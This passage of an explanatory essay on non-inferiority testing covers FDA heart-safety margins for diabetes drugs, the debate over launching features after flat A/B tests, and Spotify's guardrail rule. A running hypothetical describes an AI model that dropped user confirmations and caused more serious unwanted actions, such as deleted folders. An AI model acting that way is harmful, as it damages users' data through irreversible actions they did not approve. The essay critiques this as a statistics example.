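where $z_a = 1.96$ for a 95 per cent interval. Because the drug has no effect, the estimate $\ln RR$ varies around zero. To pass 90 per cent of the time, the company needs the threshold $\ln M - z_a\,SE$ to lie $z_b = 1.28$ standard errors above zero, since 90 per cent of a bell curve lies below that point. So $\ln M = (z_a + z_b)\,SE$. Substituting $2/\sqrt{d}$ for the standard error and solving for $d$ gives

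$$d = \frac{4(z_a+z_b)^2}{(\ln M)^2}$$

The numerator is about 42. For a margin of 1.8, the logarithm is 0.588, which gives 122 events. For a margin of 1.3, the logarithm is 0.262, which gives 611. FDA staff presented the same figures in 2018, along with figures for other margins. The last column assumes three events per 100 patient-years, where a patient-year is one patient observed for one year.

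| Margin | Events for 90% power | Highest estimate that still passes | Patient-years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88 | 1.32 | 2,933 |
| 1.8 | 122 | 1.26 | 4,067 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 1.17 | 8,533 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 1.11 | 20,367 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 1.04 | 154,233 |

Companies therefore ran these trials until they had enough events, which happened sooner with sicker patients. The same arithmetic applies to the AI assistant. With a margin of 2, the company needed 88 serious unwanted actions and had 26. At a rate of 2 per 10,000 users, reaching 88 would have required 440,000 users.

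The formula also assumes that the drug is harmless. A drug that truly raised the risk by 10 per cent would meet the 1.3 limit only about 54 per cent of the time with 611 events. One that raised it by 30 per cent would meet the 1.8 limit more than 40 per cent of the time with 122 events. That is a good reason for a second trial after approval.

SUSTAIN-6, a trial of semaglutide, is an example of the formula. Novo Nordisk designed the trial to exclude a hazard ratio of 1.8 before approval, and planned to continue it until at least 122 patients had an event and the last recruit had been enrolled for two years. Of the 3,297 patients, 254 had an event, 108 on semaglutide and 146 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.74, with a confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.95.

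The upper end was also below 1.3, so semaglutide cleared both limits in one trial with 254 events, fewer than half of the 611 in the table. So few events were enough because the drug appeared to lower heart risk. A drug with no effect on the heart would have cleared 1.3 with that many events only about 55 per cent of the time.

### Choosing a margin

The FDA did not explain in its guidance how it chose either limit. The 1.3 limit is in the middle of the range its advisers had favoured. The 1.8 limit seems to be a compromise to avoid long delays, because a company can collect 4,000 patient-years of data fairly quickly before approval, whereas collecting 20,000 would keep a useful drug from patients for years.

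A margin expressed as a ratio allows the most harm in the patients who are already at highest risk. The placebo group of the later saxagliptin trial had 3.7 events per 100 patient-years. Among such patients, a ratio of 1.3 means about 1.1 extra events per 100 patient-years, and a ratio of 1.8 means about 3. Among healthier patients with one event per 100 patient-years, the same ratios mean 0.3 and 0.8 extra events.

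How much possible heart risk is tolerable depends on what patients would lose without the drug. The FDA applied its rule only to drugs for type 2 diabetes, where doctors can usually choose among several treatments while they wait for evidence on a new one. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to stay alive, and the agency accepted that a long heart study might not be practical for them.

When the comparison is with an older drug instead of a placebo, the margin also has to allow for the older drug's own effect. Suppose the older drug cuts heart attacks by 12 per cent. A new drug that led to 30 per cent more heart attacks than the older one would then lead to 14 per cent more than a placebo, since 0.88 × 1.3 = 1.14. Small allowances can also compound. If regulators let each new drug be 10 per cent worse than the one before, the fourth could be 33 per cent worse than the first.

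The FDA has also combined a margin with a cap on the estimate elsewhere, as it did with its warning about 1.5. The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2023), a draft on how to measure benefit, considers drugs whose makers want to advertise fewer episodes of low blood sugar. A drug could achieve that by controlling glucose less well, so the maker must show that the estimated HbA1c is no more than 0.1 percentage points worse, and that the upper end of the interval is no more than 0.3 points worse. Software companies such as Spotify have to make similar judgements when they set margins for their own tests, and using the 95 per cent level is also a choice about which losses to risk.

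### Heart failure in the saxagliptin trial

The SAVOR-TIMI 53 trial did not confirm saxagliptin's early promise. It followed 16,492 patients at 788 sites in 26 countries for a median of 2.1 years, half of them on saxagliptin and half on a placebo. As Scirica, Bhatt and colleagues (2013) report in *Saxagliptin and Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, 613 patients on the drug and 609 on placebo died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke. The hazard ratio was 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.12, so saxagliptin was well within the 1.3 limit.

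Anything that blurred the difference between the groups could have helped saxagliptin pass, as the classifier's false alarms helped the assistant. About a fifth of the patients stopped taking their tablets early, and doctors gave other diabetes medicines more often to the placebo group. Scirica and colleagues checked the effect of early stopping by counting only events during treatment or within 30 days of the last dose. The ratio was then 1.03, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.17, so early stopping cannot explain the result.

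Among patients on saxagliptin, 289 were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 228 on placebo, or about 7 extra patients per 1,000 over two years. The hazard ratio was 1.27, with a confidence interval from 1.07 to 1.51. If the FDA had applied its 1.3 limit to heart failure alone, saxagliptin would have failed, because the upper end of the interval exceeded it. The agency listed cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke as events to count, and left other outcomes to the company's discretion.

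Adding heart failure to the list would not have been enough to reveal the harm. The trial had a second, broader outcome that combined the first three events with heart failure, unstable angina and operations to reopen coronary arteries. In total, 1,059 patients on saxagliptin and 1,034 on placebo had one of these events, for a ratio of 1.02 and an interval from 0.94 to 1.11. The heart failure cases made almost no difference to that count, just as the few crashes caused by turning on red hardly affected Virginia's totals.

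The excess could be due to chance, since the investigators compared many outcomes. A trial of a related drug, alogliptin, offers some support for a real effect. In that trial, EXAMINE, 106 patients on alogliptin and 89 on placebo were hospitalized with heart failure, a hazard ratio of 1.19 with an interval from 0.90 to 1.58. FDA staff noted that this increase was similar in size to saxagliptin's, and that it might have been significant in a longer trial. In April 2016 the agency added heart failure warnings to the labels of both drugs, even though alogliptin's result was not significant. However, a large trial of sitagliptin, from the same class, found a hazard ratio of 1.00 for heart failure, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.20.

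### What the other trials found

By 2018, eight trials had reported results under the guidance. The table gives each trial's hazard ratio for its main outcome, which in ELIXA also included hospital treatment for unstable angina. The confidence intervals are at or very close to the 95 per cent level, except the one for EXAMINE's main result, which is at the 98 per cent level.

| Trial and drug | Events | Main outcome | Other findings |
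|---|---|---|---|
| SAVOR-TIMI 53, saxagliptin | 1,222 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) | Heart failure 1.27 (1.07 to 1.51) |
| EXAMINE, alogliptin | 621 | 0.96 (0.80 to 1.16) | Heart failure 1.19 (0.90 to 1.58) |
| ELIXA, lixisenatide | 805 | 1.02 (0.89 to 1.17) | |
| EMPA-REG OUTCOME, empagliflozin | 772 | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) | Cardiovascular death 0.62 (0.49 to 0.77) |
| LEADER, liraglutide | 1,302 | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) | Cardiovascular death 0.78 (0.66 to 0.93) |
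| SUSTAIN-6, semaglutide | 254 | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.95) | Diabetic eye damage 1.76 (1.11 to 2.78) |
| CANVAS, canagliflozin | 1,011 | 0.86 (0.75 to 0.97) | More lower-limb amputations |
| EXSCEL, exenatide | 1,744 | 0.91 (0.83 to 1.00) | |

None of the upper bounds is above 1.17, so all eight drugs met the 1.3 limit.

Four of the drugs significantly reduced the main outcome, although the rule had never required a reduction. The most striking result was for empagliflozin. Over about three years, 3.7 per cent of patients taking it died of cardiovascular causes, against 5.9 per cent on placebo. However, non-fatal strokes, which were also part of the main outcome, were more common on the drug (hazard ratio 1.24, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.67), and it is impossible to tell from those figures whether the increase was due to chance.

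The shorter trials before approval had not shown the eye damage, the amputations or the heart failure. The FDA's limits did not cover any of these harms, but the trials that the limits required were large and long enough to reveal them. Nissen had expected something like this. *After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials* (Evidence-Based Diabetes Management, 2018) quotes him as saying that from such trials "you would learn things you didn't otherwise know".

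### The cost of proof

Critics of the rule argued that trials on this scale had become too expensive, discouraged companies from developing new drugs and pushed up the prices of existing ones. In January 2018, specialists writing for the American Diabetes Association agreed that the trials contributed to drug costs but rejected the claim that they deterred development. Nissen doubted that looser standards would make diabetes drugs cheaper.

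Delay can also harm patients. If empagliflozin prevents 22 cardiovascular deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients over three years, as its trial suggests, then more of these patients die each year that it is unavailable. Requiring drugs to meet the 1.3 limit before approval would have delayed every new drug by years. The two-step design shortened the delay by accepting a weaker guarantee of safety at first. Without the rule, doctors might have learned of empagliflozin's benefit much later, or never.

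The critics' best evidence was that eight drugs had gone through the process and none had raised the risk of the main outcome. This is strong evidence about those eight drugs but much weaker evidence about the next one. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, if 31 per cent of new diabetes drugs were harmful to the heart, eight clean results in a row would still occur one time in twenty (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The eight drugs also came from only three classes, so their results are not independent. Companies may have abandoned risky candidates because they expected them to fail, and the record would not include those drugs. Someone who wanted to drop the regulator's rule needed a further argument, such as an understanding of how a new drug works or good early data.

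### The 2018 vote and the 2020 withdrawal

In October 2018 the FDA asked its advisers whether companies should have to rule out an unacceptable heart risk for every new diabetes drug, with or without a warning sign. They voted 10 to 9 in favour, but the split exaggerates their disagreement. Some of those who voted no did so because of the words "regardless of the presence or absence of a signal", according to the FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019). BioCentury's *FDA panel backs shifting diabetes CV safety studies to premarket* (2018) also attributed the close vote to a confusing question.

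All the members wanted changes. They thought the rule had helped patients and doctors but focused too narrowly on blocked arteries and high-risk patients, and they wanted companies to study heart failure and kidney disease too. They reached no consensus on the values of 1.8 and 1.3. A majority wanted to replace the two steps with something simpler, and many supported a single limit before approval, for example 1.5. A limit of 1.5 would require 256 events by the formula, about twice as many as the 1.8 limit and less than half as many as the 1.3 limit.

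In March 2020, the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and published a draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (FDA, 2020), with no standard limit on the risk ratio. Its reasons were that no trial had found an increase in heart attacks or strokes, and that its advisers had wanted requirements after approval to depend on warning signs in each drug's own data. Lisa Yanoff, the acting head of the FDA's diabetes division, said the new approach would provide "broader, valuable safety information" (Mezher, 2020, *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*).

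The draft instead sets minimum amounts of exposure to the drug. A company should have at least 4,000 patient-years in its late-stage trials, with 1,500 patients treated for a year or more and 500 for two years or more. At least 600 patients should have cardiovascular disease, 600 should be over 65 and 500 should have moderate or severe kidney disease. A patient can count in more than one of these three groups, but together the groups should include at least 1,200 different patients. Companies must still have experts review cardiovascular events, and the FDA may ask for enough events to rule out a particular risk if it has a specific concern.

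However, the number of events from a given exposure depends on how sick the patients are. Suppose a company has 4,000 patient-years on its drug and as many in a comparison group, with one cardiovascular event per 100 patient-years, roughly the rate in the trials before 2008. It will have about 80 events, enough to exclude a ratio of 2.1 with 90 per cent power if the drug is harmless. If the patients are sick enough to have three events per 100 patient-years, it can exclude about 1.5. The new standard clearly improves on the 18 events in alogliptin's original application, but a drug that raised heart attacks by 30 per cent could easily meet it without anyone detecting the increase.

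### The position in 2026

In May 2026 the FDA still listed the 2020 guidance as a draft. HbA1c remains the basis for approval, and companies still run large heart trials, partly because a good result lets them advertise a benefit. Tirzepatide was approved for type 2 diabetes in May 2022, according to Consultant360. Its maker, Eli Lilly, compared it with an older drug, dulaglutide, in 13,299 patients. *FDA Approves Mounjaro to Reduce Cardiovascular Risk in Type 2 Diabetes* (Smith, 2026) reports a hazard ratio of 0.92 for cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke, which met the trial's noninferiority margin but did not show that tirzepatide was better. Because dulaglutide protects the heart, the FDA accepted this result as evidence of benefit and extended the approval in August 2026.

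The agency still acts on suspected harms that no trial set out to measure. On November 9, 2026, it required every drug in the class that includes semaglutide and tirzepatide to carry a new warning about a rare condition that can permanently damage sight in one eye. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026) reports that the trial analysis behind the decision contained only 15 probable cases, and that the FDA described the risk as potential. With 15 cases across two equally sized groups of patients, a result is significant only if at least 12 cases are in one group. If the drugs doubled the risk, the test would detect the increase about one time in five.

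## The dispute over launching features whose tests came out flat

Many software teams launch a change even when its A/B test is flat, meaning that the metric the change was meant to improve did not improve significantly. Experimenters call this "shipping flat". These teams usually have to satisfy only their own managers, whereas a drug maker with an inconclusive trial has to satisfy a regulator.

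Ron Kohavi, who ran experimentation at Microsoft and later worked at Airbnb, wrote a note in early 2020 against launching features whose tests came out flat. The statistician Kaiser Fung replied on a blog, and Andrew Gelman of Columbia University took up the exchange in *Priors on effect size in A/B testing* (2020), where people who run such tests professionally joined in. The discussion was mostly about features that might be useless, but teams use the same reasoning to launch features that might do harm.

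### Kohavi's objections

GrowthBook's *Designing A/B Testing Experiments for Long-Term Growth*, an account of a webinar with Kohavi, lists four reasons teams give for launching a flat result. One is that the change at least isn't hurting anyone. Kohavi answers that the test may have been too small to detect harm, and that "not statistically significantly worse" does not mean safe to ship.

The other reasons given for launching are that the team's morale depends on it, that the change prepares for later features, and that it is strategic. Kohavi replies that a useless feature still adds code that someone has to maintain, and that a team can celebrate what it learned instead. If a change is meant to prepare for later features, he says, managers should ask whether they would ever go back to the old version. If it is strategic, they can test part of the strategy first.

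A commenter on Gelman's post gave a less flattering reason for launching flat features. By the time a test ends, many people have worked on the feature for months and want to record a win. An analyst who fights a flat launch uses up goodwill they may need later to stop a plainly bad one. Fung replied that this happens a lot, and that teams often try to overturn even clearly negative results.

Small losses can also add up. Kohavi (2022), in *Raise the Bar on Shared A/B Tests*, suggests asking the finance chief about a series of flat launches that might each have lost up to 10 per cent. In the paper's example, 5 per cent of a site's visitors buy something. With about 30,000 visitors in each arm, a test has 80 per cent power to detect a 10 per cent relative fall in purchases, but it would detect a 2 per cent fall only about 8 per cent of the time. Ten launches that each reduced purchases by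 2 per cent would together cut them by 18 per cent, and most of the tests would have looked flat.

Kohavi's main cautionary example is the third pane of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In 2012 Microsoft redesigned the results page with three columns, one of them a social sidebar with answers from the user's friends. Microsoft's *The new Bing* called the redesign the most significant change since Bing's launch three years earlier. According to GrowthBook, about 100 engineers had worked on the third pane, and experiments had not shown that it was worth having. Managers launched it to all users anyway, for strategic reasons. After another year of experiments that showed no value, Microsoft removed it, at what GrowthBook calls "significant costs".

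Kohavi and Thomke (2017), in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments*, report that the pane cost more than $25 million to develop and produced negligible gains in engagement and revenue. Microsoft had presumably spent much of that money before deciding to launch. The launch led to another year of work and then the pane's removal, and neither account gives a figure for what these cost. Neither account suggests that the pane hurt users, so the case is good evidence that useless features are expensive to keep but provides little evidence about hidden harm.

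### The case for launching anyway

The software engineer Erik Bernhardsson defends such launches in *In defense of false positives (why you can't fail with A/B tests)* (2014), arguing that even a badly run A/B test probably does a company good, because improving a website is not like a drug trial. The value of testing depends on the gain from launching something that works, the loss from launching something that doesn't, and the share of ideas that are good to begin with. Most candidate drugs fail and a bad one can injure people, whereas a bad sign-up button means the wrong colour and some untidy code. Bernhardsson adds that "a feature can't be horrible if metrics aren't tanking", and that few A/B tests show negative results.

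The claim about negative results doesn't hold everywhere. Kohavi and Thomke report that at Microsoft, about a third of tested ideas proved effective, a third had neutral results and a third had negative results. But Bernhardsson's main argument is that a company can tolerate many mistakes if they do little damage and are easy to undo.

Critchlow (2021), in *We're doing business, not science*, makes a more careful case for launching after a flat result. Will Critchlow's company, SearchPilot, tests changes meant to bring websites more visitors from search engines. When a test was inconclusive, its consultants kept telling clients to undo the change. Critchlow told them to recommend launching by default if the change was cheap and the reasoning behind it was strong. Many real improvements are too small to detect, and a company that launches only changes proven to work misses all of them. Critchlow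 thinks scientists need high confidence in a result, while a business trying to beat its competitors can act on something closer to the balance of probabilities.

Suppose a site has 100 possible changes whose effects are too small to detect. If 60 of them each raise traffic by 1 per cent and 40 each lower it by 1 per cent, launching them all raises traffic by about 22 per cent. If the proportions are reversed, launching them all lowers it by about 19 per cent. The policy therefore helps only if inconclusive ideas are good more often than bad, which the tests could not show. Critchlow relies instead on the strength of the reasoning behind each change, but Microsoft's even split suggests that plausible ideas often fail.

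If gains and losses roughly cancel out, the decision can depend on maintenance costs, which count against a new feature but favour a change that simplifies the product. One commenter on Gelman's post was happy to launch changes with flat results because many of those tested at their company were simpler algorithms or replacements for outdated technology. For such changes, the test is a check that nothing has broken. Georgiev (2017) also argues in *Non-Inferiority Designs in A/B Testing* that A/B tests need not always look for an improvement, and Kohavi, in his note, accepted flat launches in some situations, which he called non-inferiority scenarios. However, a flat result from a small test would rarely pass a proper non-inferiority test.

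Critchlow is also stricter about damage than "launch by default" suggests. SearchPilot may recommend undoing a change if damage looks more likely than benefit, even when the result isn't significant, or if the change is risky and the uncertainty is too wide. Both reasons would apply to the AI assistant that stopped asking for confirmation, which had 16 affected users against 10 and a confidence interval that reached 3.5. Lukas Vermeer, who ran experimentation at Booking.com, gave Critchlow a rule for inconclusive tests of decent ideas, "deploy if you like, but don't claim you have learned something". By that rule, a company may take the risk of launching, but it can't cite the flat result as evidence of safety.

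### Which harms a launch would reveal

The argument that mistakes do little harm assumes that a company will soon notice a bad launch and can undo it. That assumption is roughly true for software crashes. Microsoft's Office applications get hundreds of new features a month, all protected by A/B tests. When one of them increases crashes, Microsoft quickly identifies and disables it, according to *The Imperfections of A/B Testing* (Kohavi, 2024). Crashes are frequent enough to count, the software can record them automatically, and most users can reopen the program.

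The assistant's serious unwanted actions are much rarer, and some are permanent. If dropping the confirmations doubled the number of users harmed, 2 more users in every 10,000 would suffer such an action. Even if all of them gave up on the assistant, the share of users completing a task would fall by at most 0.02 percentage points, while the company's test could reliably detect only changes of about 0.9 points or more. No metric would fall sharply, and usage might even rise, since users had found the confirmations tiresome.

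A defender of launching could reply that the launch is itself a better test. Suppose the original test ran for two weeks and missed a doubling in the rate of harm. Among ten million users, about 143 people a day would be affected at the old rate and 286 at the doubled rate, so one day of full use would reveal the increase.

That is a good argument if the company learns of the harm the same day, but people may discover a missing folder weeks later or never report it. Switching the feature off brings back the confirmations but not the folders, and each day of delay harms about 143 more people. A staged release would at least limit the damage while the reports come in.

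### Measuring damage that the team expects

Fung objected to the idea that these launches were neutral. Fung wrote that non-inferiority was "wishful thinking" in most of the situations where Kohavi would accept launching a feature after a flat test. Fung argued that people should admit they expect such changes to make the metrics worse, and use the test to find out by how much.

Kohavi and Thomke describe tests in which Bing deliberately slowed down its search results and found that every 100 milliseconds made a 0.6 per cent difference to revenue, or about $18 million a year. Bing also delayed any feature that slowed the page by more than a few milliseconds until the team had sped up that feature or another part of the product. This kept small losses from accumulating unnoticed. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Introduction and Motivation*, mention that Bing knowingly accepted losses from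 some monthly packages of advertising changes because of legal requirements or limits on space.

A team that asks only whether the assistant is worse can answer "not significantly", but a team that asks how much worse has to report the whole confidence interval. That interval includes a tripling of the harm, which few managers would find reassuring.

Gelman agreed that the choice should depend on costs and benefits. A non-significant result is partial information, and acting on it requires a decision analysis, which weighs the possible effects by their probabilities and costs. Gelman added that it often makes sense to expect a negative effect, since most proposed innovations are bad ideas. On this view, a team could be justified in launching a new button colour and holding back the assistant even if both tests gave the same p-value.

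Fung recommended settling part of the dispute before the test by having the team proposing the change and the other teams it affects state the benefits and drawbacks they expect and agree on what to do if the result is positive, negative or neutral. Luke Sonnet, GrowthBook's head of experimentation, described a rule of this kind from Twitter. When the number of daily users rose, but not significantly, a change could launch only if engagement also rose and no guardrail metric was negative. Otherwise it went to a review, and unclear results meant undoing the change. This rule puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to launch, although a small test can still miss damage to a guardrail metric.

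### Adjusting a feature until it passes

Kohavi warned in particular about teams that find a feature significantly harmful, then adjust and retest it until one version's result is non-significant. At that point, he wanted another test with high power to confirm that the organisation was not "p-hacking", or trying variations until it gets the statistics it wants.

Suppose that dropping the confirmations doubles the harm and that the adjustments make no real difference. A test with 50,000 users per arm misses a doubling 57 per cent of the time, as calculated earlier, and detects it 43 per cent of the time. If three attempts are independent, the chance that all three detect the harm is

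$$0.43^3 \approx 0.08$$

So at least one attempt passes about 92 per cent of the time. The table gives the probability for larger tests and other numbers of attempts.

| Users per arm | Power to detect a doubling | One attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 43% | 57% | 92% | 99% |
| 123,000 | 80% | 20% | 49% | 67% |
| 164,000 | 90% | 10% | 27% | 41% |
| 287,000 | 99% | 1% | 3% | 5% |

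Even with 80 per cent power, the usual target, a team that tries three times has about an even chance of getting a harmful change through.

Teams adjust a feature to fix it, and sometimes they succeed. A commenter on Gelman's post pointed out that changing a feature between tests can be a legitimate part of developing it, unlike reanalysing the same data until something turns up. Suppose each adjustment has a one-in-four chance of removing the harm and otherwise leaves it doubled. Out of 1,000 adjusted versions, 250 would be harmless and 750 would still double the harm. About 244 of the harmless versions and 428 of the harmful ones would pass, so 64 per cent of the versions that pass would still be harmful.

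A team that looks only at its latest test ignores the evidence from earlier ones. Suppose the first version's test had 24 harmed users against 10 in the control arm, a significant difference, and the adjusted version's test had the 16 against 10 of the original example. The two risk ratios, 2.4 and 1.6, are less than one standard error apart, so chance could easily explain the apparent improvement. If the adjustment did nothing, the team can combine the tests, which gives 40 harmed users against 20, a risk ratio of 2.0 with an interval from 1.2 to 3.4.

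Bing's relevance team, which works on search quality, guarded against the same problem when measuring benefits. Its engineers could refine an idea through several tests, but Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain that only the result of a fresh test of the final version counted towards the team's annual target. A company could likewise require a fresh test of the final version whenever an earlier version had shown statistically significant harm. For the assistant, a fresh test with 90 per cent power to detect a doubling would need 164,000 users per arm, more than three times as many as the original test. The company would also have to limit the number of attempts, because a team that could run this larger test three times would get a version that caused such a doubling through 27 per cent of the time.

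## Spotify's rule for launching a tested change

Spotify has a written rule for when a tested change should launch, so its teams don't have to argue about it after every test. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* sets out the rule and its mathematics. It was written by Mårten Schultzberg, Sebastian Ankargren and Mattias Frånberg, who worked on the company's testing software. For guardrail metrics, the team that wants to launch has the burden of proof, as drug makers did under the FDA's guidance. But for rare harms the strict version of the rule needs more users than many companies have, and Spotify's software also offers a weaker check that makes launching the default again.

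### The four conditions

The software recommends a launch only if all of these hold:

1. At least one success metric, meaning a metric that the change is supposed to improve, is significantly better.
2. Every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior, so the data exclude a worsening as large as the margin.
3. No metric is significantly worse.
4. The experiment has failed none of the checks on its own quality.

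In the paper's example, a team wants people to play more music. The success metric is minutes of music played, and minutes of podcasts played is a guardrail, in case listeners just switch from podcasts to music. The software also runs an inferiority test on both metrics and on the share of users whose app crashes. The quality check compares the sizes of the two groups. If users should have been split evenly and one group is clearly larger, the set-up is probably broken.

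The second and third conditions overlap. In a test with just enough data, a guardrail that passes the non-inferiority test can't also be significantly worse. But the noisiest metric determines the experiment's sample size, so the other metrics have more data than they need. A change can make those metrics significantly worse while keeping them within the margin, and the third condition then blocks the launch. The software repeats the inferiority tests while the experiment is running, so a team can stop a damaging experiment early.

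The first condition rules out launching a change with a flat result. For changes that aren't meant to improve anything, such as an update to a software library, Schultzberg's *Experiments with Smaller Samples* suggests a "rollout", a gradual release that a team can judge on guardrails alone.

### Correcting for several metrics

The more metrics a team tests, the more likely at least one result is a fluke. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg show that success metrics need this correction but guardrail metrics don't.

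Spotify's rule requires improvement on only one success metric. If a useless change is tested on three independent success metrics, each at the 5 per cent level, it has a 14 per cent chance of appearing to improve at least one. Testing each at the 1.67 per cent level reduces that chance to about 5 per cent.

A change has to pass every guardrail, however. If it improves the success metric but worsens one guardrail by exactly the margin, it passes that guardrail at most 5 per cent of the time, no matter how many others there are. If it also worsens a second, independent guardrail by the margin, it passes both at most 0.25 per cent of the time. Extra guardrails can only make a harmful launch less likely, so testing each one at a stricter significance level would require more data for no benefit.

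Each extra guardrail makes a good change more likely to fail, because it is another test that the change can fail by chance. If every test has 80 per cent power and the metrics are independent, a harmless change has a 33 per cent chance of passing five guardrails and an 11 per cent chance of passing ten.

Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the false-positive and false-negative rates that the company accepts for the whole decision, with $S$ success metrics and $G$ guardrails. Leaving aside the third and fourth conditions, the settings for each test are

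$$\alpha_{\text{success}} = \frac{\alpha}{S}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{guardrail}} = \alpha, \qquad \text{power} = 1-\frac{\beta}{G+1}$$

A good change can fail on any of the $G$ guardrails or on the success condition. The chance of failing at least one is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is $(G+1)\times\beta/(G+1)=\beta$. This holds even if the metrics are correlated.

The inferiority and quality tests can also stop a good change by false alarm. The company sets a total false-alarm rate $\alpha_-$ for them and divides it equally among the tests. If there are $D$ additional metrics tested only for deterioration and $Q$ quality tests, each test gets the level $\alpha_-/(S+G+D+Q)$. The false-negative rate for each success and guardrail test then becomes

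$$\beta^* = \frac{\beta-\alpha_-}{(1-\alpha_-)(G+1)}$$

The formula works only if $\alpha_-$ is smaller than $\beta$. If false alarms alone could stop more than 20 per cent of good changes, no amount of data would guarantee 80 per cent power.

Suppose the company with the AI assistant has one success metric, tasks completed, and four guardrails: serious unwanted actions, crashes, response time and cancelled subscriptions. For 80 per cent power overall, each of the five tests needs 96 per cent power. If the metrics are independent, a good change then passes all five tests 82 per cent of the time ($0.96^5$), compared with 33 per cent if each test has 80 per cent power. Raising the power of each test from 80 to 96 per cent takes about 75 per cent more data. Setting $\alpha_-$ at 1 per cent raises the power needed per test only slightly, from 96 to 96.2 per cent.

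Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg checked the rule in simulations with five success metrics, five guardrails, two other metrics tested for deterioration and two quality tests. They ran each setting 100,000 times, with targets of at most 5 per cent false launches and at least 80 per cent power. The good change in the table improves every success metric and harms no guardrail.

| Share of experiments that end in a launch | Change with no effect, independent metrics | Good change, independent metrics | Good change, closely correlated metrics |
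|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.7% | 25.5% | 61.8% |
| Stricter significance levels only | 1.6% | 32.3% | 75.6% |
| Spotify's corrections | 4.2% | 85.9% | 95.2% |

The rule held back about seven in ten good changes when the metrics were independent and power was not corrected. With the correction, it launched more good changes than intended when metrics were correlated, meaning the experiments were larger than necessary. The authors accept the larger experiments because the method is easy to explain and works without knowing the correlations.

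The power correction reduces false negatives, which in a non-inferiority test are harmless changes that fail. The margin and the limit on false positives protect users from regressions, meaning metrics that get worse. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* is therefore misleading when it describes the correction as a way to avoid missing regressions.

### A margin of 1.25 for the assistant

Suppose the company sets a margin of 1.25 on serious unwanted actions, much stricter than the margin of 2 it used earlier. If it launches to ten million users, of whom 2,000 would have been harmed anyway, the margin corresponds to 500 more. The formula for the FDA's limits gives the number of events. For 80 per cent power, $z_b$ is 0.842, so

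$$d = \frac{4(1.96+0.842)^2}{(\ln 1.25)^2} \approx 631$$

At a rate of 2 per 10,000, the test would need roughly 3.2 million users across both arms, about 32 times as many as the original test. If the company also wants 80 per cent power for the whole decision with four guardrails, it needs about 1,100 events and 5.5 million users. Spotify could run a test this large, since most of its experiments include tens of millions of users.

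With 631 events, the assistant passes only if the estimated ratio is below about 1.07, for example with 305 harmed users in the control arm and 326 in the treatment arm. An assistant that truly raises harm by 25 per cent passes 2.5 per cent of the time. An assistant that raises it by 10 per cent is well within the margin but passes only about 36 per cent of the time. The test would need about 1,900 events and 9 million users to give that version an 80 per cent chance of passing.

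In *Suffering from a Non-inferiority Complex?*, a guide from the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, Nettiksimmons wrongly states that a test needs fewer users if the new version is slightly worse than if the two versions are equally good. The guide's example is a test of a satisfaction score with a margin of 0.1 points, which needs 2,103 users per arm if the versions are equally good. If the new version is 0.01 points worse, the test needs about 2,600 per arm, but the guide gives 1,737 because of a sign error.

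With only the original 100,000 users, a harmless assistant would meet the 1.25 margin about 7 per cent of the time.

### When the company can't reach 3.2 million users

The company could run the test longer. If the original test took two weeks, the same users would need about 63 weeks to produce 631 events. That would delay the launch and its benefits by more than a year, and by then the assistant would probably be a different product.

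A wider margin is quicker. The table gives the cost, with 80 per cent power for this one guardrail.

| Margin | Events needed | Users needed | Extra people harmed per ten million users at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3,457 | 17.3 million | 200 |
| 1.25 | 631 | 3.2 million | 500 |
| 1.5 | 191 | 955,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 66 | 330,000 | 2,000 |
| 3.5 | 20 | 100,000 | 5,000 |

The original test was therefore big enough only for a company willing to accept three and a half times the harm.

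Schultzberg also suggests relaxing the error rates. If a change exactly at the margin is allowed to pass 5 per cent of the time, as in Spotify's simulations, rather than 2.5 per cent, the test needs only about 2.5 million users. Cutting the power to 50 per cent reduces the requirement to about 1.5 million. A harmless assistant then fails the test half the time, but harmful changes are no more likely to pass, so a company that worries mainly about harm should reduce power first.

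Some of Schultzberg's other advice works better for common metrics than for rare harms. Leaving out users who never encountered the change removes noise from a metric such as listening time. It helps less with a rare harm, because precision then depends on the number of harmed users, and the excluded users add few of those. Adjusting for users' past behaviour also helps little if hardly anyone has had a serious accident before. Capping extreme values could even hide the harm, since with a cap of ten lost files per user, someone who lost 5,000 would count as having lost ten.

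The company could count a more frequent event, such as actions that users undo within a minute. If 2 in 100 users do this, the company would need only about 32,000 users to observe 631 events. However, it would have to assume that undone actions rise and fall with deleted folders, much as regulators once relied on blood sugar as a guide to heart risk. The count would also miss actions that do permanent damage, because users can't undo them.

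### Guardrails without a margin

The company could also leave the margin blank, in which case Spotify's software runs an inferiority test instead of a non-inferiority test. Schultzberg sums up this policy in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* as "we ship the feature if there is no evidence of harm". This kind of guardrail doesn't increase the required sample size, because the team plans the sample around the improvement it hopes to detect.

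Schultzberg's defence is that teams will release features with or without experiments, so a test that catches severe damage is better than no test. Choosing a margin is hard for a team that has never tracked the metric, and insisting on one could put the team off experiments. Almost all Spotify teams use non-inferiority tests within a year of starting. Schultzberg describes a ladder with four steps, from lowest to highest: no experiment, no evidence of harm, evidence that any harm is limited, and evidence of an improvement.

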